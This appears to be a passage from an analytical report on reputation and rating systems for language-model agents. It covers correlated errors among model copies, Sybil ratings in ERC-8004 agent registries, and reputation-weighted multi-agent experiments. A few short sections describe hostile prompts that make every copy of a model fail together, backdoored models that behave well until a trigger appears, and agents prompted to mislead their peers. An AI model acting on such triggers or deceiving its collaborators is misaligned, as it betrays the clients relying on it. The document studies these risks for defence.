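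Records from many copies can give a much better estimate of the model's average, but only if the copies did different tasks. Suppose ten copies each complete the same 100 test contracts and succeed on 90 per cent overall. If the client treats these as 1,000 independent results, it will calculate a margin of error due to luck (one standard deviation) of 0.95 percentage points. But if the copies' errors on the same contract have a correlation of 0.5, the ten results for each contract count as only 10/(1 + 0.5 × 9), or about 1.8, independent ones. The whole test then counts as about 180 results, and the margin of error is 2.2 points. If the copies always fail on the same contracts, the test counts as only 100 results, because the other 900 are duplicates.

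To measure the model, a scorer should therefore give each copy different contracts, which also reveals more of the model's weak spots. Identical contracts are better for comparing two copies' prompts and tools, because contracts that are hard for both don't affect the difference in their scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of that difference is 3 points over 100 shared contracts, compared with 4.2 if each copy gets its own set.

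A pooled record is also useful only within limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict each of their reliability guarantees to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested. A translator's record should likewise count for less when its operator switches to a new version of the model. The record is also no evidence of whether another operator will keep contracts confidential, since each operator decides that separately.

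Pooling gives operators an incentive to abandon bad records. If a careless prompt earns an agent a poor rating, its operator can register it again under a new name and start at 87.5 per cent. Any error in the model's estimated average also affects every copy. If A's tests happened to contain few contracts with the troublesome clause, the client will overrate all forty translators that run the model and may hire several before it discovers the mistake.

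## How strongly the errors of copies are correlated

The examples so far used assumed values for the correlation between copies' errors, mostly 0.1, 0.5 or 1. In the measurements below, the errors of repeated runs of one model on the same task have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Giving the copies different roles lowers the correlation slightly in one study and a great deal on some tasks in another. Using a different model of similar accuracy can cut it by about half.

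### Repeated runs of one model

The experiment in which Bara found growing overconfidence also measured how similar one model's readings are to each other. A small language model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo stated the revenue of one business segment, a second segment's revenue as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the unstated total.

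A report could be wrong because of its memo or because of the model's own mistakes. Bara made each memo deviate from the company's true revenue by a random amount, typically 50 on an average revenue of 500. Runs that read the same memo all shared its deviation and could also make the same mistakes.

The overconfidence appeared in the first test, on 300 companies. With 32 reports from one memo, a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time did so only 26.3 per cent of the time, and the typical error was about 5.5 times as large as the range implied.

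The second test kept the number of reports at 16 and varied how many separate memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, the range contained the true revenue 40.0 per cent of the time. When each came from its own memo, the figure was 92.7 per cent, the same as for a method with information about which reports shared a memo.

Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated that the model's reading errors on the same memo have a correlation of 0.719. The variance of the memos' deviations was 2,518.7 and that of the reading errors 5,107.8. Two reports on one memo share all of the first and 71.9 per cent of the second, so the correlation between their total errors is

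(2,518.7 + 0.719 × 5,107.8) / (2,518.7 + 5,107.8) ≈ 0.81

The effective-number formula gives 32/(1 + 31 × 0.81), so 32 such reports are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Bara does not give this figure, but it agrees with the first test, in which averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the variance of the error from 9,177 to 7,510, a factor of 1.22. If the client cares only about whether the model read the document correctly, as with a translation, the relevant correlation is 0.719, and 32 readings are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

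These numbers come from one small model, one kind of task and invented documents. Much of the difficulty was arithmetic, which a stronger model might rarely get wrong. Bara considered a larger model but could not use it because it offered no control over the randomness of its answers.

Still, a test on quite different material gave a similar result. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, graded models on benchmark questions with known answers and found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model tested.

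A correlation that high means that a model is consistently right or consistently wrong on most questions. Suppose a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its runs would have a correlation of 0.8 if it was always right on 86.4 per cent of questions, always wrong on 6.4 per cent, and equally likely to be right or wrong on the other 7.2 per cent. Asking again can change the answer only for that last group. Other patterns would give the same correlation, but in all of them most errors recur.

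### Different roles, prompts and temperatures

Operators can try to make copies differ by assigning them roles or by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of each word more random. *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) measured the effect of both on panels of simulated medical specialists. All the specialists ran the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B, and suggested diagnoses for written cases.

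| Two specialists with | Error correlation | Pairs measured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same role, same temperature | 0.690 | 7 |
| Same role, different temperatures | 0.677 | 63 |
| Different roles, same temperature | 0.648 | 18 |
| Different roles and temperatures | 0.652 | 8 |

Five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.690 are worth 1.33 independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.648 they are worth 1.39. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the two margins of error overlap. In a second model, the correlation fell by a similar amount, from 0.667 to 0.644.

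The panel was nevertheless useful. Over 570 cases, five specialists who discussed their suggestions found 60.7 per cent of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1 per cent for a single agent and 53.7 per cent for a vote among 35 repeated answers. The discussion procedure alone does not explain the gain, since one agent that went through the same steps found only 47.6 per cent. A likely reason is that the panel was compiling a list, so one specialist could add a diagnosis that the other four had missed. Small differences between copies help more when compiling a list than when voting on a single answer.

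Roles made a much larger difference on some tasks in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026). Three agents running GPT-5.5 judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as an expert in the subject. Across six data sets, the correlation between two roles ranged from 0.29 to 0.98. The correlation between the sceptic and the advocate was lowest on claims from Wikipedia (0.29) and scientific claims (0.38). The correlation between the advocate and the expert was high on all six data sets, from 0.67 to 0.93. The agents read one another's arguments before settling on a verdict, which may have raised all these figures.

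The correlation between roles can be low even when neither agent has information the other lacks. A sceptic that rejects more claims will err mostly on true ones, and an advocate that accepts more will err mostly on false ones. Their errors then fall on different cases because they apply different thresholds to the same judgement. Ji concluded that the debates mostly moved this threshold.

Rewriting the roles did not produce complementary agents either. Ji tried eight sets of prompts on 120 further examples, and the panel was wrong on the same 49 under all eight. The best set was right on the other 71, so a vote among the eight could not have beaten it.

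Tools and separate sources of information might reduce the correlation more than roles do, because they can give a copy something its weights lack. Ji suggests both as remedies but doesn't test them. Bara's second test supports the idea for separate documents, but direct measurements of how tools affect the correlation are hard to find.

By contrast, communication between copies tends to increase the correlation. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that ran the same base model often succeeded or failed together, and working in a chain or debating often strengthened this tendency. The correlations were much higher on two sets of factual questions than on mathematics and reasoning tests. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) found that copies' answers to a questionnaire became less independent after they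 had interacted. The effect appeared in the main model and in eight variants, though its size varied. The questionnaire had no wrong answers, so this is only indirect evidence about errors.

### Different models

Errors are also correlated between models from different companies. In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models and measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed on average 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the corresponding figures were 42.3 and 12.7 per cent.

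These percentages leave out how often two models err on the same question, so they are not error correlations. Random picking is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people working separately would often choose the same ones.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. This may be partly because strong models get only the most misleading questions wrong. Different brand names did not reliably mean different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that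 both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More recent studies do report error correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are equivalent to between four and six independent voters.

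All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points.

Kohli also found that rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the average correlation between 0.39 and 0.40, and that asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. None of these changes made the nine different models more independent. But Kohli applied each change to all of them together, so the test doesn't show what happens when copies of one model receive different prompts.

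Two models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than two from different developers, with correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Chen found similarly small gaps, 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixture of subjects and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder test. These comparisons are between different models, so they are weak evidence about copies, which share all their weights.

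The clearest comparison between copies and different models also comes from Chen, who matched six models for accuracy. The errors of two different models in this group had a correlation of 0.42, about half the 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. A vote among three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model. The table lists the main figures and what ten agents with each correlation would be worth. The studies used different tasks, so small differences between their figures mean little.

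| Agents compared | Source | Error correlation | Worth of ten agents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One model, repeated answers | Chen | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| One model, repeated readings | Bara | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| One model, same role | Coburn and colleagues | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| One model, different roles | Coburn and colleagues | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Different models, similar accuracy | Chen | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Different models, seven developers | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |

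If the errors of copies have a correlation of 0.7 and those of different models 0.4, the importer would do as well to ask two different models as to ask all forty copies in the directory. The forty copies are equivalent to 1.41 independent agents, and the two different models to 1.43.

This holds only if the second model is about as accurate as the first. Chen formed every possible panel of three from 15 models of mixed quality. On the harder questions, the majority answer was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

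*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows why accuracy can matter more than diversity. The study used simple classifiers to detect whether a model treats a claim as true from its internal activity, and applied them to 15 models with public weights. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

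The earlier formula for two agents failing together gives a similar result. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both accept a given false claim from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces that chance to 4.2 per cent.

Correlations between different models also depend heavily on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports correlations from −0.45 to 0.50 between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on four tasks. A negative correlation means that one model tended to do well where another did badly. The paper correlated scores rather than right and wrong answers, but its results show that different models do not always fail together.

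The correlation also depends on the form of the answer. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1 per cent. Some of the 17 problems may have had faulty answer keys, which would have marked even correct answers wrong.

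For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, by contrast, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions in the same test, and every model tested failed on the same ten. With enough models, at least one will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. A translator has no options to pick from, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every translator in a directory would fail on the same clause.

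### Models that rate similar models

Correlated errors also distort ratings. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without seeing the right answers. They separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

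Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, since the similar models might have been better. The correlation then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, at 51 per cent against 41.

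Shared errors are enough to produce this bias, even if a judge doesn't favour its own style. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge accepted every wrong answer that matched its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

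The same thing would happen in a directory where agents rate one another. The earlier examples of peer ratings assumed that copies always err together, but the measured correlations are lower. Suppose each of the fifty translators is wrong on 10 per cent of jobs, and the correlation between two translators' errors is 0.7 if both are among the forty copies and 0.4 otherwise. Each agent approves work that matches its own answer. For simplicity, assume that two agents that are both wrong always make the same mistake.

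Two copies then disagree on 5.4 per cent of jobs, and any other pair on 10.8 per cent. All fifty agents are equally accurate, but a copy gets good ratings 93.5 per cent of the time and each of the other ten agents 89.2 per cent. If an agent that never makes a mistake replaces one of those ten, it still ranks below all forty copies. It gets good ratings only 90 per cent of the time, because every rater rejects its work on the jobs that the rater gets wrong.

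The size of this gap depends on the assumptions. If wrong translations usually differ, copies will approve fewer of each other's mistakes and lose some of their advantage. The studies by Goel et al. and Kim et al. also used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with definite answers, so it is uncertain how strong the bias is among current agents doing open-ended work.

### Shared weaknesses to hostile input

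All these correlations come from ordinary questions that nobody designed to make a particular model fail. An attacker can choose the input, and Gradient Institute argues that a single hostile prompt can make every agent built on one model fail at the same time. This general argument has no measurement behind it, but the mechanism is plausible, since copies that respond alike to ordinary text are likely to respond alike to hostile text.

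An agent that makes few errors on normal work can still fail often on wording devised to confuse its model. A translator that misreads one contract in a hundred might misread nearly every contract containing such wording. If the wording misleads a copy four times out of five, about 32 of the importer's forty copies will misread the same document. An attacker with access to the model can also search for such wording in private, so the failed attempts never appear in any agent's ratings.

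Prompts and tools could matter more for attacks than for ordinary errors. An operator that screens incoming documents, or limits what its agent can do with them, may stop an attack that succeeds against other copies. The number of the forty copies that would fail therefore depends on their operators' precautions as well as their shared weights.

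## Reputation among AI agents in open registries and experiments

The importer's directory is imaginary, but public registries where anyone can list or rate an agent now exist. ERC-8004, a standard for such registries, came into use on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger to which anyone can add entries for a small fee and from which nobody can delete them. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. Most of the ratings came from reviewers who appeared to be Sybils.

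### What the registries record

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which the owner can sell. The token points to a file in which the owner describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. The standard fields that Xiong and colleagues describe don't include the model the agent runs on, though an owner can mention it in the description.

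The reputation registry lets any account rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. A rating is a number, to which the reviewer can add up to two labels of their choice, such as "uptime", and a link to evidence, such as a record of payment. There is no official score. A client chooses which reviewers to count, and the registry returns the plain average of their ratings. According to the standard, averaging everybody's ratings invites Sybil attacks. Working out which reviewers deserve trust is left to outside services, which had not yet emerged when Xiong and colleagues wrote.

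The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work. A validator might repeat a task with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a computation ran as claimed. The registry would play a similar role to the witnesses in the 2001 remailer design. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on any of the three blockchains.

By mid-May the identity registries held 173,473 entries, but few of these were working agents. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. Ownership was also concentrated, with 1 per cent of wallets on Ethereum owning 58.5 per cent of the agents there. Some of this concentration is innocent, since platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. One account on Base, for example, received 6,975 tokens and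 passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

Many entries were near-duplicates. Of the roughly 98,700 agents with usable descriptions, 77 per cent used one of the fifty most common texts. Agents with the same description may well run the same software, and perhaps the same model, but there is no way to confirm this from the registry.

### How little a rating costs

The three reputation registries held about 155,000 ratings, many of which could not be compared. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, 730 of the ratings were revenue figures.

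Since the registry sets almost no limit on the number, one reviewer can move an agent's average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a reviewer who wants the average to be t submits

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but agents' scores could still be manipulated. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs only one rating of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one extra rating of 100 would be enough to bring the median agent's average to 90 on each blockchain. The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

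These costs are tiny even compared with the small sums agents earned. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating there.

Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither a payment record nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment used to pay agents. A reviewer might have used a free service, so a missing payment doesn't prove that a rating is fake.

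### Tracing reviewers to their funders

A new blockchain account needs coins to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first ones. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on. They treated reviewers as a possible Sybil group if their funding led back to the same source, even on different blockchains. They left out funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain.

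| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

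Accounts with the same funder can have different owners. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange wallet will appear to have the same funder, as will customers of a platform that sets up their accounts. The percentages of flagged reviewers may therefore be too high.

The evidence against the largest groups is stronger, because their members also behaved alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and most of these ratings were exactly 70. In a separate check of accounts funded through smart contracts, Xiong and colleagues found 80 reviewers on Base run by the same operator. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

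### Proposed repairs

The most important fix Xiong and colleagues propose is to limit influence per funder instead of per account. Reviewers funded from the same source would count as one group, and the group's total weight would be capped. The ban on rating one's own agent would extend to everyone in the owner's funding group.

Exchanges make this rule hard to apply. If the registry treats an exchange's wallet as an ordinary funder, thousands of unrelated customers will share one small allowance. If it exempts exchanges, an attacker can withdraw coins from one exchange account to any number of new wallets. The registry could instead group reviewers by verified identity, which Xiong and colleagues also suggest, but someone would have to verify those identities.

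They recommend several other changes:

- a fixed scale for each label;
- a median or trimmed average in place of the plain average;
- a limit on how much one reviewer can count, since one had rated the same agent 1,181 times;
- proof of a payment or completed task with every rating;
- a cost for submitting ratings that rises with their influence.

A registry would need to check proof of payment. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence, because the registry accepts whatever the reviewer enters. Even a genuine payment may be weak evidence, since an owner can pay its own agent from a second wallet and lose only the fees. The proof is more useful if the registry also compares how the two wallets were funded.

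None of these repairs would correct an error that honest copies of a model share. In the earlier example of 100 translation agents, 80 run a model that misreads a certain clause. If those 80 have separate owners, they will probably have separate funders too, and each can prove that it paid for the work it rated. A median protects a score against a minority of bad ratings, but the copies are the majority, so their shared mistake will determine the median when a contract contains the clause.

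### Whether an agent can carry a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models have nothing stable for a reputation to attach to. A registry entry identifies a name or an account, but the agent's behaviour depends on its weights, prompt, tools and memory. The operator can change any of these between jobs and keep the ratings. Hu and colleagues compare rating such an agent to giving one credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate personality states may not share memories.

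This instability makes several kinds of fraud easy. An operator can earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. It can abandon a bad record and register again. It can also build a record within hours by having an agent do many small jobs, then cheat on one large job.

Hu and colleagues also argue that bad ratings don't discipline an agent. A human trader remembers losing customers and has a reason to behave better. A model's weights stay the same after a bad job, and the operator can erase any record the agent has stored of its punishment. Deleting the agent achieves little when an identical one can replace it in seconds. They conclude that clients should rely on technical limits and constant monitoring rather than reputation.

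The strongest reply is that reputation serves two purposes, and neither requires the agent to have a lasting self. One is deterrence, which works if a bad rating hurts someone who can change how the agent behaves, such as the operator, who loses business and can fix the prompt or choose another model. Hu and colleagues accept a similar point about companies, whose reputations matter because shareholders and employees suffer when those reputations fall. They also accept that holding operators responsible works for today's services, but they worry that responsibility will fade as chains of delegation grow longer and some agents run without any identifiable owner. That gives clients a good reason to avoid ownerless agents, but the reputations of other agents can still be useful.

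The other use of reputation is prediction, which requires only that past results help predict future ones. Fixed weights are an advantage here, because a model that misread a clause yesterday will probably misread it tomorrow if nobody has changed the model. A record can therefore apply to a specific combination of weights, prompt and tools.

Hu and colleagues propose something similar called "configuration binding", which would link an agent's identity cryptographically to its components. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. A record that resets when the agent changes is still a reputation, although they present the proposal as part of an alternative to reputation. The difference is that it defines more clearly which agent the record belongs to. They leave open how large a change must be to count. An agent's memory may change with every job, so a strict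 rule would erase its record almost as fast as it formed.

A client could instead discount the record according to what changed. In the earlier two-level example, the average success rate was 80 per cent, and an agent with 90 successes in 100 jobs had an estimated rate of 89 per cent. If its operator replaces the prompt and tools, the client can treat the agent as a new copy of the same model, with an estimate of 87.5 per cent. If the operator replaces only the model, only the part of the record attributed to the prompt and tools carries over. That part accounts for 25/134 of the agent's ten-point lead over the average, so the estimate falls to about 82 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent for an unknown agent. The client can make these adjustments only if it learns about the change.

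A developer can also change many agents at once by updating the model they share. Hu and colleagues point out that providers update models without notice while the agents keep their old ratings. If the developer behind the forty translators releases a new version, all forty records may go out of date on the same day, and the importer can't guard against this by spreading work among them.

One of Hu and colleagues' objections still holds when the configuration is fixed. Researchers have trained models that behave well until they encounter a particular trigger and then behave differently, and a long record of good work may not include that trigger. Hu and colleagues also cite Cheng and Friedman's theorem as an argument against reputation for agents, but the theorem applies only to symmetric rules.

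### Separate scores for separate skills

An agent whose configuration never changes can still be good at one kind of work and bad at another. Xia and Wang, whose test of fourteen agents came up earlier, study scores that depend on the skill a job requires. The difficulty is that an agent may have done only a few jobs of each kind. Their estimator therefore borrows evidence from related skills:

score = Σ wⱼnⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼnⱼ

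Here nⱼ is the number of jobs the agent has done with skill j, and sⱼ is its average result on them. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the skill the job requires, β for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose a translator has handled two shipping contracts, one of them correctly, and twenty sales contracts, eighteen of them correctly. If β is 0.1, its score for shipping contracts is

(1 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (1 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.7

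Without borrowing, the score would be 0.5 and would rest on only two jobs.

In simulations, borrowing helped most when agents differed widely, evidence was scarce and skills were correlated. Xia and Wang measured the benefit by regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one chosen. With very different agents and one job per skill, borrowing reduced average regret from 0.176 to 0.107. With many jobs per skill, it made little difference.

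The fourteen real agents combined four base models with four scaffolds. Each attempted the same 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The best agent overall succeeded on 48.8 per cent of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each of the seven apps raised this to 54.2 per cent. In both cases, the winners were chosen using the same results that measure their success, so choosing by app can't score lower than choosing one agent overall, and luck may explain part of the gain. On a harder set of 380 tasks, choosing by app raised the average score by only one percentage point.

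### Using one skill to fake another

An attacker can exploit borrowing between skills. Xia and Wang simulated an agent with a perfect record on note-taking tasks and no record on phone tasks, which it could not do. The honest agents' results on the two skills correlated at 0.86, so borrowing looked justified. With β at 0.1, the attacker got the top score for phone tasks and received all of them. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94.

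The attack is cheap because of the way the estimator divides. If an agent has no phone jobs and B note-taking jobs with an average result of s, its phone score is

βBs / βB = s

β and B cancel, so one successful note-taking job earns the same phone score as a thousand, and limiting how many jobs an agent can report does not help. In the simulations, capping the amount borrowed did not help either. Setting β from the measured correlation between skills also did not help, because that correlation was real.

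The defence that worked was to refuse to borrow evidence from other skills for any agent with no direct record on the target skill, which brought the regret from the attack back to zero. An attacker could get round this rule by first failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 successful note-taking jobs to win phone tasks again. After two or more failures, 64 successes were not enough.

The cancellation also suggests a defence that Xia and Wang did not include in their comparison. The estimator does not account for the amount of evidence behind a score, and a client can correct this by starting every agent with some imaginary average results. Suppose each agent starts with ten phone jobs at an average of 0.6. An honest agent that scores 0.94 on 24 real phone jobs then has an estimate of 0.84, leaving aside what it borrows from other skills. An attacker with one successful note-taking job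 has an estimate of 0.604 and needs more than 150 such jobs to overtake the honest agent. The drawback is that an honest newcomer also starts near the average.

### When it matters who did the rating

Xia and Wang did not use trust propagation, because a program checked every result. A client with the verified record of a result doesn't need to work out how much to trust the agent that forwarded it. Evidence about each skill was scarce, however, so they borrowed evidence across skills rather than across raters.

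Messengers still matter somewhat because they can withhold records. An operator that forwards its agent's successes and hides its failures can mislead a client even if every record is genuine. A public log of all attempts would solve this without the need to score raters.

Xia and Wang give translation, summarisation and writing as examples of work that no program can judge. The evidence about such work is somebody's opinion, so a client needs to know whether the rater is competent and honest. This makes trust propagation useful again, but it also brings back the exposure to Sybils and collusion.

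Copies distort ratings on these same tasks because one copy can approve another's mistake when no program marks the work. Trust propagation is therefore most needed where copies are the worst raters.

### Experiments that weight agents by reputation

Two recent experiments gave language-model agents more or less influence according to their reputation. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines the answers of ten agents, up to three of them malicious. The agents ran on four to seven models, with up to three agents on most of them, and the system had information about which agents shared a model.

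MiniRep estimates the quality of each answer without access to the correct answers. It uses how well the answer agrees with those from other models and the verdict of a small language model trained to recognise correct work. It also checks for signs of manipulation. An agent's reputation depends on the long-term and recent quality of its answers and on any suspicious behaviour. For each task, the system adjusts these reputations based on the current answers, picks seven agents and combines their answers by a weighted vote or a similar method.

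The total weight of a group of copies can't exceed the weight of its strongest member multiplied by

1 + 0.15(√m − 1)

where m is the number of copies. Three equally good copies together count as 1.11 agents. By the effective-number formula, that would be right if their errors had a correlation of about 0.85, a little above the 0.7 to 0.8 that researchers have measured for repeated runs of one model. The cap is too generous for large groups, because it keeps growing. Forty copies could count as 1.8 agents and a thousand as 5.6, while at a correlation of 0.7 no number of copies is worth more than 1.43.

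In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took their method from ad hoc networks, in which devices relay one another's messages without fixed equipment. Their five agents all ran the same commercial model, but their prompts assigned them different roles. "Identically configured" means only that every method in the comparison used the same five agents.

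In this system, called RAPS, each agent uses the shared model to check the messages it receives. It records whether each sender's message was useful or contained an error, and gives recent results more weight. It can ask other agents for their records, and accepts a report if it trusts the reporter or the report is close to its own opinion. The resulting reputations influence where the agents send their messages.

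| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Were the agents copies? | Some were, in known groups | All were, with different roles |
| What the score tracked | Estimated quality of answers and signs of manipulation | Whether other copies judged messages sound |
| Baseline | The best of seven other methods | The same system without reputation |
| Gain without an attack | 7.5 points in mathematics; between −2.0 and 0.25 on other measures | 0.8 to 1.3 points |
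| Average or range of gain under attack | 7.6 points in mathematics; between −0.9 and 1.6 on other measures | 3.9 points with one hostile agent in five; 49.7 with three in five |

MiniRep's gain in mathematics is substantial, but reputation may not be the main cause. MiniRep inspects the current answers before the vote, while the other methods rely on past performance or on no record at all. Zhang and colleagues compare complete systems, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the inspection, the reputation or the cap on copies. They also tested malicious agents that built up a good reputation before attacking. On programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best other method in five of eight such tests and tied in two, but its lead was only one to three tasks out of 100.

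One of the other methods was EigenTrust, but the experiment did not test how it propagates trust. The agents did not rate one another, so Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same set of ratings, derived from the system's own quality estimates. When all raters agree exactly, propagating trust between them changes nothing, and each agent's score is its share of the net positive ratings, mixed with a small equal share for everyone.

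RAPS comes closer to the missing experiment on trust propagation among known copies, because its agents share opinions about one another. But these opinions travel only one step, and the main comparison removes the entire reputation mechanism, so it doesn't show what sharing opinions contributed. The study also doesn't measure how often the copies made the same mistakes.

The rule for accepting reports could also lead copies to distrust an agent that is right. If four copies miss an error and a fifth agent spots it, the fifth agent's report will differ from what the others believe, so they may reject it and trust that agent less. The blame rule for relays would penalise a lone correct agent in much the same way.

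When all five agents were honest, reputation raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 86.9 to 88.2 per cent. The published MMLU scores all fit a test of 153 questions, which would make the gain two questions. With three hostile agents and two honest ones, reputation raised accuracy from 33.3 to 83.0 per cent. A single agent working alone scored between 81.7 and 83.7 per cent, depending on the prompt. Reputation therefore kept the hostile agents from doing much damage, but the group did no better than one honest agent.

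### What ratings can distinguish among copies

The hostile agents in RAPS had the same weights as the honest ones, but their prompts told them to mislead. Reputation worked there because this difference in prompts led to false output that the other copies could often detect.

The AppWorld results suggest the same conclusion. The best agents for the payment app and the music app both ran GPT-4o, but with different scaffolds. Each app had only about two dozen tasks, so luck may have decided some of these comparisons. Still, ratings for each app could in principle help a client choose between two agents that share a model.

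If copies also share their prompt, tools and memory, their ratings differ only by luck. Suppose forty identical translators each have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at any job, and each does 100 separate jobs. The best record among them will typically show 96 successes and the worst about 83. A client that picks the translator with the best record will expect it to succeed on 96 per cent of future jobs, but on average it will succeed on only 90 per cent.

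When prompts and tools do differ, the value of a copy's rating depends on how many jobs it covers. In the two-level example, these differences have a variance of 25. At a success rate of 90 per cent, luck adds a variance of 90 over ten jobs and 9 over a hundred. After ten jobs, the real differences therefore account for 25/115, or 22 per cent, of the variation in ratings, and luck accounts for the rest. After a hundred jobs, the real differences account for 25/34, or 74 per cent.

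With enough evidence, ratings can identify which operators write better instructions, supply better tools or keep their services running. The choice of raters determines whether ratings also reward an operator for correcting the model's own weakness. If one of the forty translators uses a legal dictionary to read the troublesome clause correctly, a scorer with a reliable translation will rank it above the rest, but the other copies would penalise it, as in the earlier examples of peer rating.

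## Finding out which agents share a model

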